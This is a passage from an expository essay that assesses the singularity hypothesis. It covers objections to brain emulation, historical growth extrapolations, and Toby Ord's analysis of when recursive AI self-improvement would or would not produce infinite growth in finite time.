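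The same study supports Cannon on copying. The simulation ran all three games perfectly, and its makers needed to know only how the transistors connect and how a single transistor behaves. If neuroscientists had equally good rules for each type of neuron and connection, they could simulate a brain without understanding it. They don't have those rules, and the fly results suggest that a missing detail, such as the strength of a single class of connections, can change how the whole system behaves.

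### Nicolelis and the analogue brain

Some critics think that even perfect data would not be enough. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University known for connecting monkeys' brains to robotic arms, said in 2013 that "the brain is not computable". He and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel developed the argument in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015).

Neurons communicate partly by spikes, which resemble the ones and zeros of a digital computer. But this activity also creates electromagnetic fields, which vary smoothly through the brain and affect when neurons fire. Nicolelis and Cicurel argue that thinking depends on this continuous loop between spikes and fields. They conclude that a digital computer cannot reproduce the loop, because it works in discrete steps with a limited number of digits. They add that a brain constantly rewires itself, and that Turing proved there are no computers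 that can calculate most mathematical functions.

Laboratory experiments have confirmed that the brain's electromagnetic fields influence neurons. But engineers routinely simulate such fields on digital computers, and they can make the error as small as they like by using more digits and shorter steps. Kurzweil gave this answer to critics of digital computing in his 2005 book. Nicolelis could reply that in a chaotic system even a tiny error eventually grows large, so the copy would drift away from the original. But the original brain would also behave differently if it could live the same day twice, because the channels that let electric charge into neurons open and close partly at random. Since the brain works despite this noise, it cannot depend on values being exact to the hundredth decimal place.

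The point about Turing doesn't establish much either. Most functions are uncomputable, but it does not follow that the brain computes one of them. To show that it does, Nicolelis would have to identify a process in the brain that no program can approximate, and he has not done so. A weaker version of his argument is more plausible. If fields matter a great deal, an emulation will have to include them and will need far more data and computing power.

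### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), claimed to prove that the mind is not a computer, starting from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules of proof, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

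Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which contradicts G. So F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although a machine running F cannot prove it. They conclude that, since the same holds for any F, no machine can be equivalent to the mathematician.

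Hilary Putnam had already given the most effective reply in 1960. The mathematician has proved only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a short list of familiar axioms, but the F that matters here would describe everything a human mathematician could ever come to believe by proof. It might run to billions of lines, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. Experts have misjudged even short systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. A mathematician might therefore be a machine without being able to tell which one, or whether it is consistent.

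Penrose tried to avoid this in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He asked mathematicians to suppose that they are equivalent to some formal system F, and argued that this contradicts their knowledge that their own methods are sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that claiming to know one's own methods are sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the person making the claim is a machine.

Penrose also needs a physical process that computers cannot simulate. An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough, since it can solve some problems faster than a normal computer but cannot compute anything that a normal computer never could. He therefore proposed that a future theory of quantum gravity will turn out to be uncomputable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain uses this uncomputable physics in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark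 calculated in 2000 that the quantum states involved would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, whereas neurons work in thousandths of a second. Hameroff and others dispute that calculation, but so far there is no evidence of uncomputable physics anywhere.

### Whether minds need bodies

Other critics accept that the brain might be computable but deny that a brain, or a program, could be intelligent by itself. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to judge depth and to put out its paws when it came near a surface. The passenger learned to do so only after it had spent time moving about freely. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks applied this lesson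 to AI, arguing that intelligence grows out of dealing with the physical world and that researchers who start with abstract reasoning have no foundation for it.

An experiment with the simulated fly supports part of this. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful runs, rotated the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees, and replayed them with the senses switched off. The fly reached 2 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 94 per cent from the same position with its senses on. Much of what looks like knowledge in the brain is continual correction through sensory feedback from the world.

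But that fly had no physical body. If a mind needs a body, engineers can provide a robotic or simulated one, as Minnick and colleagues did. The embodiment argument is therefore an objection to running a brain alone in a computer. Providing a body adds work to any emulation, but the need for one doesn't limit what machines can do.

Language models are a harder case for Brooks, because they learned to reason mainly from text. A defender of embodiment can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models got their understanding of the world from us. That seems right, but it also means that a machine can acquire a good deal of intelligence second-hand. The limits should appear in skills people have written little about, such as calming a frightened horse or telling by feel that a bolt is about to strip.

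### Which doubts still matter

Allen and Greaves described three possible routes to human-level software and spent most of their essay on the two based on the brain. AI has since advanced by the third, which they dismissed most quickly. Systems that now prove previously unproven theorems are large networks of very simple units, trained on data rather than copied from a brain. Loeb conceded in 2015 that dense networks of "1950s style neurons" might make whole professions obsolete, even if engineers learned nothing more from biology.

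Another problem with applying the complexity brake to AI is that it assumes progress depends on understanding. Engineers keep improving their models without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. The complexity of the human brain is therefore no longer a reason to expect AI progress to slow down, though progress may still slow for other reasons, including the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

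The Gödel argument is compatible with everything AI has done in mathematics, because it implies only that each machine has some truths it cannot prove. A machine with that limitation could still prove the Riemann hypothesis and redesign its own training software. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would rule out an intelligence explosion only if better AI required the particular insight that machines lack, and nothing in AI research appears to require it. Nicolelis's argument has the same gap, since a machine that works differently from a brain does not need to reproduce the brain's fields.

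Emulation still matters as a fallback. If trained networks stopped improving short of human ability, Chalmers's equivalence premise would rest mainly on copying brains, and the wait would probably be decades. Emulations could also have large economic effects, because they would by design be able to do every kind of mental work that people do, including the parts nobody has written down, and companies could copy them like software. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy of such workers that doubles every month or so.

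Embodiment matters mainly for the economic version of the hypothesis. A program can work on its successor without a body, although making more chips takes physical work. Growth of the kind Hanson describes also requires mines, power stations and building sites, so an AI's inability to do physical work is another bottleneck.

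## Whether past trends point to a singularity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, forecast in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Their forecast is an early example of the argument that growth has been accelerating for so long that we can predict a singularity by extending the curve, without any theory of brains or machines. Others have since made the same argument using lists of inventions and stock prices.

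### The 1960 population forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the date, so the bracket gives the number of years left until the vertical asymptote. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the number of years left halves. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which gives 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020.

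The table compares the formula with the years when the world population actually reached each billion. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists these years up to 1999.

| Middle of | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
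| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the actual population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1 per cent around 1970 and had been falling since. A total can stay close to an accelerating curve for decades after its growth rate starts to fall.

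Von Foerster and his colleagues chose a hyperbola because they thought a larger human population might grow faster. Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth, but people can communicate and work together, which might help a larger population find better ways to feed itself. The researchers expected technology to keep up with demand until people were "squeezed to death", unless governments could hold families to a little over two children. The world average is now a little over two children per woman, mostly because people chose smaller families as they became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception.

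### Kremer's model and the broken loop

Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory, turned this reasoning into an economic model in 1993. It has three assumptions. More people produce more inventors, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the population, L. Better technology lets the land support more people. And income per person stays at subsistence, because any extra output goes to feeding extra children. Population can then grow only as fast as technology allows, so its own growth rate is also proportional to L:

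dL/dt = constant × L²

This is the growth equation with r = 2. Kremer tested it on population estimates from the past million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in line with the population. The model also fits a natural experiment. While the inhabited land masses were isolated from one another, technology advanced fastest in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, and more slowly in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

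The third assumption stopped being true once extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. New ideas no longer produced more inventors at the old rate, and hyperbolic growth ended. A defender of the singularity hypothesis can reply that AI would restore the loop, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI researchers, whose numbers don't depend on birth rates. That is a fair reply, but it no longer relies on past trends, since two thousand years of human population data cannot show how strong the loop would be with machines in it.

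### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Population now seems to be following an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. While A is a tiny fraction of M, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at the rate k. A grows fastest in absolute terms when it reaches half of M, and then its growth slows. In the next table, each curve starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year.

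| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 7.38 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| 60 | 403 | 288 | 388 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 749 | 2,297 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 957 | 6,878 |

After 40 years and more than fiftyfold growth, the lower ceiling has reduced the total by 5 per cent and the higher one by half a per cent. Few historical records of technology are accurate enough to detect either reduction. The LessWrong forum page *technological forecasting* makes the same point and adds that all real exponentials eventually stop.

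Data that cannot rule out a ceiling on growth cannot locate one either, which limits the critics who often treat this uncertainty as settling the matter. Their prediction that growth will follow an S-curve is compatible with growth stopping next year or after another millionfold increase. The same is true of hyperbolic growth. Ord points out that a hyperbola would probably stop fitting the data at an earlier date than an exponential, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

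### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for a general law of acceleration includes lists of milestones, from the first life to the computer. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with lists from 15 other sources, which gave much the same line. The writer Kevin Kelly raised a more damaging objection, that such a chart always puts the singularity at the time someone draws it. If people remember one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100, one from ten and one from last year, the gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, so history seems to speed up tenfold at each step. A chronicler in 1500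 who remembered events the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500.

Adding more lists doesn't help, because their authors all look back from roughly the same date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* cites a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up independently of Kurzweil. Panov's list fits a curve with a singularity around 2027, but its agreement with Kurzweil's is much less impressive if both lists include fewer events from the distant past for the same reason.

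These objections do little to weaken Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045, which has a different basis. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached it largely by extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much computing would transform society.

### Modis's alternative

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled one of the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used and became a harsh critic of his. In *The Singularity Myth*, he calls Kurzweil's book "para-science" and complains of imprecise definitions, poorly checked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. He thinks the milestones trace the first half of an S-curve.

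Modis assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to that time. He then plots these values by milestone number instead of date and fits the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to them.

An exponential fits Modis's original 28 milestones about as well as a logistic does, except for the last point, but the two curves give very different forecasts. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports that the exponential predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the logistic predicted none before 2033. He argued that none had appeared, so the logistic was right.

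In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and 14 years later than the first milestone in the exponential forecast. The exponential forecast did worse overall because it also included four more milestones by 2021. Modis refitted his curve to 14 milestones of human history and still finds that complexity is peaking about now. He expects the next milestone around 2050.

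Modis's data show no decline so far. The gaps between the last six milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, none longer than the one before, so the falling half of the bell curve lies entirely in the future. Kelly's objection also applies here. Each of the first eleven milestones is between 1.8 and 4 times as far from the year 2000 as the next one, as one would expect if people remember about the same number of events each time they look twice as far back. Modis raised this possibility in the 2012 *Singularity Hypotheses* collection, over what he calls the editor's "vehement objections". He now replies that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten. That may be true, but somebody still has to choose them, and ChatGPT supplied 25 of his 128 candidate events.

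*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) also argues from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder increases throughout, but complexity rises and then falls as two plain layers turn into intricate swirls and then into a uniform brown liquid. Modis suggests that society may be near the swirling stage. But nothing replenishes the order in a cup of coffee, whereas the Earth keeps receiving energy from the sun and giving off heat to space. The physics allows for a peak in society's complexity but doesn't determine when it would come, and Modis describes his use of milestones as a heuristic.

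### Huebner's decline

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, claimed in 2005 that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took about 7,200 innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873, and American patents per person peaked in 1915. By 2005 the innovation rate had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

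Huebner's result depends mostly on dividing by population. Seven innovations a year per billion people meant about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, and a runaway process depends on the total. His figures support the economists' finding that each researcher now contributes less, although most of the people he divided by were not researchers. His list also treats every entry as equally important, and a reference book's editors may not yet have recognized the best recent work. Patent counts depend on the law and on what companies find worth patenting. Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, and Myers made the same criticism of Kurzweil's list.

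Huebner's curve was a poor forecast. In 2024, two of the three winners of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry received it for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in innovation to the rate of the Dark Ages.

### Singularities as crises

Some complexity scientists accept that growth has been hyperbolic but expect it to end in a crisis or a change of direction. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to two thousand years of population and economic output and to two centuries of American share prices. In a simple fit to the population data, the curve became infinite in 2078. They then added oscillations that become shorter as the date approaches, a pattern also found in models of cracking materials and stock market crashes. This moved the date to 2056, and repeating the fit on different parts of the data gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. They interpreted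 the date as an abrupt transition to a new regime and did not expect anything to become infinite.

They knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, and called this a "rounding-off" of the singularity. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In an idealized model the speed becomes infinite, but friction stops a real coin just before that. They argued that the slowdown came only 80 years early, which is 4 per cent of the period they studied. But this means that both acceleration and slowing down count as evidence for the same transition. Their best fit without the oscillations implies population growth of nearly 5 per cent a year in 2026, while the true figure is below 1 per cent.

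Johansen and Sornette's share price forecast is easier to check. They extended their fit to forecast a Dow Jones index of between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 at about half the forecast level. They had warned readers not to trust the extrapolation close to the singularity.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, including the physicist Geoffrey West, derived a similar crisis from data on cities in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). They compared hundreds of cities and found that many quantities are proportional to population raised to a power, β (beta). For new patents in the United States, β is 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 21 per cent more patents per person. For petrol stations, β is 0.77, so the larger city needs about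 15 per cent fewer per person. Wages, serious crime and new AIDS cases have a β above 1.

They then assumed that a city uses its resources to maintain the people it has and to add more:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

N is the population, Y₀ sets the level of resources, R is the resources needed to maintain one person and E is the resources needed to add one. If β is below 1, the city stops growing at some maximum size. If β is above 1 and the city starts with enough resources, growth is hyperbolic. Resources run out before the population becomes infinite. The city then stagnates and collapses, unless a major innovation resets the equation and starts a new cycle.

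Each innovation that resets growth delays the asymptote for less time than the one before. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of a million people has about 50 years before the asymptote. With a scaling exponent β of 1.15, that falls to 35 years at ten million people and 25 at a hundred million. If every cycle multiplied the population by ten, an infinite series of cycles would fit into about 170 years, so the pace of innovation would also have to become infinite.

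The argument's weak point is that it predicts how cities will grow from comparisons between cities. Large cities produce more patents per person than small ones in the same year, but this does not show that a single city follows the same curve as it grows. The team found successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth in New York's history, which is suggestive, but New York is only one city. The equation also assumes that societies use surplus resources to support more people, and the 1960 forecast failed because rich societies stopped doing so.

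### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, each curve flattens, but the total keeps growing about tenfold per decade for as long as the replacements keep coming.

Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replies that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next, while things "regroup and reorganize themselves". But there may be no visible slow period if engineers are already improving the next technology when the old one levels off.

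Progress in computing has often continued past expected limits. When Gordon Moore described what became known as Moore's law in 1965, he projected the trend only ten years ahead, but it lasted for decades. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Processor speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and AI researchers moved to graphics chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

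That record is a good reason to doubt claims that a computing trend will end because one method is near its limit. It is weaker evidence about technology in general, because people tend to cite the trends that survived. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that the top speed of aircraft and spacecraft rose exponentially until people reached space, then stopped rising, while progress in DNA sequencing suddenly became several times faster.

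Stacked S-curves also support the singularity hypothesis less than Kurzweil's critics sometimes fear. S-curves that arrive at regular intervals add up to exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth requires each new curve to arrive sooner than the last, as in the city model. Moore's law, the most famous example of stacked S-curves, only kept a steady doubling time, and even that took ever more research effort.

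## Whether self-improvement could produce infinite growth in finite time

Hyperbolic growth requires improvements to arrive at ever shorter intervals, but shorter intervals alone don't guarantee it. Singularity Weblog's *A Mathematical Proof of the Singularity* mistakenly argues that if the time between inventions keeps shrinking, the total time taken by all possible inventions must be finite. Suppose the first invention takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year, and so on. The first 83 inventions take just over five years, the first 12,367 take just over ten, and the total grows without limit. Infinitely many inventions can fit into a finite time only if the intervals shrink faster than this.

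Ord concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a vertical asymptote, meaning infinite growth in finite time, is much harder to reach than the usual growth equation suggests.

### The condition for a vertical asymptote

The usual equation makes the speed of progress depend on a power of current capability, A^r. Ord allows any function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives:

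t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches a vertical asymptote at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero, or A would stop growing at a finite value.

With powers of A, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Other functions don't behave so neatly. Ord's main example is:

dA/dt = A × log A

When f(A) is A log A, the solution is A = A₀^(e^t), an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, such as when f(A) is A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. With A log A and a starting value of 2, the first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 years, and the nth takes roughly 1/n of a year. The doubling time eventually drops below any fixed length, so A overtakes every ordinary exponential. But the doubling times add up without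 limit, as the inventions did, so A never becomes infinite. It still reaches about 5 × 10^44 after five years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had explored the same boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his first model, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed then reaches infinity on a finite date. Moravec thought the model too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He was surprised by how much he could weaken its assumptions and still get a singularity. One occurs even if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, but if computing power is merely proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that a function very like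 A log A also avoids a singularity, while squaring the logarithm produces one.

Kurzweil preferred growth of this kind. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil proposed A log A because it has no asymptote, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In the epilogue to *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he estimated that the whole universe could support about 10^90 calculations a second. He allowed one speculative exception to this limit, in which a future civilization creates and colonizes other universes. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that he uses the term "singularity" "as a metaphor". Critics who object that nothing can grow to infinity are therefore not disagreeing with Kurzweil, the singularity's best-known advocate.

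It would take some luck for real AI research to follow A log A, but Ord suggests one way it might. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because colleagues help one another a little, total progress is proportional to A log A. But he admits that the range between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow in this model, and that duplicated work or the growing difficulty of finding ideas could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

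### Self-improvement in rounds

The growth equation assumes continuous feedback, with each tiny improvement in AI immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, developers have to finish training a model before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this feedback loop to the howl produced by a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter for acoustics, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

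If capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after one year. If it instead grows in year-long rounds that each add A², it reaches only 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about ten trillion after six years. In this case A never becomes infinite, however steeply the gains rise, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

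The only escape is for the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the gains they bring. His theorem states:

A has a vertical asymptote if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

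For growth to be infinite in finite time, the rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many finish by any given date, so they add only a finite amount. If the gains add up to a finite total, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then.

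Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord gives two examples, shown here with a first round of one year and A starting at 1. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, or about two years and a month, A has 620 digits, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A is about 3.1 after four rounds and about 70 after fifty years, but it reaches infinity in a little over a hundred years.

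Doubling times can therefore suggest that growth will become infinite by a certain date when it won't. Suppose every round of self-improvement takes a year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. If the gains are spread evenly over each year, the doubling times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A series that keeps halving like this adds up to 24 months, so capability appears to become infinite at the end of the second year. But each round still takes a year, so capability remains finite at every date.

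Ord's conclusion does not depend on AI development happening in separate rounds, which a sceptic might dispute because thousands of researchers make overlapping improvements all the time. He notes that a smooth equation in which today's progress depends on capability some fixed time ago also has no asymptote. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) contains a proof for a similar model, in which new systems take a fixed time to deploy while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the latest ones. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. Growth can still be extremely fast, because the exponent of A is multiplied by r in each period of delay. With r = 2 and a one-year delay, A might eventually grow from 100 to 10,000 in one year and to 100 million in the next. The proof does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel, but any physical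 channel takes some time.

### Solomonoff's explosion, with and without a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) published an early model of such an explosion in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Computing costs were halving about every four years, and he assumed the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines can do the community's work, spending on computers enlarges the community. Computing then becomes cheaper, which enlarges the community further.

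In Solomonoff's equations, the size of the community always reaches infinity, and spending determines when. If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to all human computer scientists, reaching infinity takes less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff did not believe the community would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the equations would break down near that date. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

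The version that people usually repeat is simpler. It is the speed explosion in chip design, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each round doubles computing speed and so halves the length of the next, which gives a total in years of:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

The total time is 3.5 years after three rounds and 3.996 after ten, and it never exceeds 4. Speed doubles each round and so grows without limit, which means both of Ord's conditions hold and speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that speed doesn't have to double each round. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

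If no round can take less than a month, the first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and speed rises 32-fold in just under four years. The sixth round would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every round after it. Speed then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth and does not become infinite in finite time.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
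|---|---|---|---|
| Two years (no speed-up) | × 4 | × 4 | × 32 |
| Six months | × 16 | × 64 | × 65,536 |
| One month | × 64 | × 262,144 | × 3 × 10^23 |
| None | Infinite | – | – |

Where the floor lies matters far more than whether one exists. With a floor of one second, the process would follow the original curve for about 26 doublings, until the machines were about 60 million times faster than at the start. With a floor of six months, it would follow the curve for only three doublings.

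### What keeps rounds from shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He distinguishes feedback loops of very different lengths. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades. Developing a better way to train a model's basic abilities takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.

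The short loops would be enough for a runaway process only if they could continue on their own. Ord expects them to run out quickly, because better instructions can improve an unchanged model only so much. Further progress then has to wait for a new model or new chips.

Training takes time because each step adjusts the result of the one before, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. Researchers also often need the result of one experiment before they know what to try next. Chip manufacture is slower still, since each wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps, and a new production method may need new equipment first. AI could shorten all of these, perhaps a great deal. But if a six-month round of self-improvement includes one month that nobody can shorten, rounds can become at most six times faster. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI keeps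 cutting the time needed to train its successor, and notes that they don't expect the cuts to continue forever either.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model of delayed feedback. As AI does research faster, "the delay itself becomes limiting". Its length also determines how soon anyone could tell that a runaway process had begun.

Ord sketches how an explosion might unfold if rounds of self-improvement have a minimum duration and each multiplies capability by a constant factor. At first, capability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. A hyperbola might fit this phase well. Once rounds reach their minimum duration, growth becomes exponential again, at a pace set by machines. Finally, capability levels off near some upper limit. If each round instead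 adds a constant amount, growth is linear once rounds reach their minimum duration.

### How much this changes

The theorem is more useful for correcting growth models than for setting limits on AI. A continuous model such as Davidson and colleagues' must fail by the date on which it reaches infinity, and one likely reason is that each generation takes some minimum time. A critic cannot use the theorem to show that AI will not pull far ahead of people, because capability that doubled every month would never reach infinity in finite time but would still grow about four thousandfold a year.

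Progress could be dangerous without continued acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and had no other effect, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. The shape of the curve would be unchanged, but safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

Ord also acknowledges that his theorem classifies processes by what happens as they approach infinity, whereas every real process stops before then. He hopes that distinctions which are natural in the idealized case remain useful in the finite one, as they often do in computer science, but he can't guarantee it. The two examples above give some reason for doubt, because the process that counts as a singularity is the one that hardly anyone would notice for fifty years.

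No measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because progress can later speed up or slow down. Ord still counts an r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. A pattern in which capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after has no asymptote, though many modellers would diagnose it as hyperbolic growth. Continued for a year, it would multiply capability about 310 times. Near the borderline between growth with and without an asymptote, tiny differences decide the outcome, and existing measures of AI capability are far too noisy to detect them.

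Some measures could also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if a machine's error rate on some set of tasks falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and then to zero, the average time between its mistakes rises tenfold and then to infinity, although the machine has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord warns that METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete behaves somewhat like this.

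He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. A company's benchmark scores could keep rising at a steady rate while its generation time fell from a year to a month, so the falling generation time would give an earlier warning.

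## Whether the course of AI can be predicted at all

Forecasts of an AI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it, usually treat capability as a single quantity that follows a smooth curve. AI development looks more like the systems that complexity scientists study, whose many parts react to one another. A few laboratories and chip makers, their investors and several governments all adjust to one another. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, an event of a kind that growth equations don't include, Chinese laboratories put more effort into training good models with less computing power.

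Forecasts can also change what they predict, because a government that expects a runaway process may try to slow it. Forecasters usually deal with this by adding a condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and expect that in 2027 AI will probably become so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. The condition makes the forecast easier to defend, but it leaves out whether anyone will deliberately slow AI development, which is one of the hardest things to predict.

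### Chaos, emergence and irreducibility

Sensitivity to initial conditions, or chaos, means that a tiny difference at the start grows until two histories have nothing in common. One example is a sequence that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap roughly doubles with each step, and after about 20 steps the sequences are unrelated. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only about three steps.

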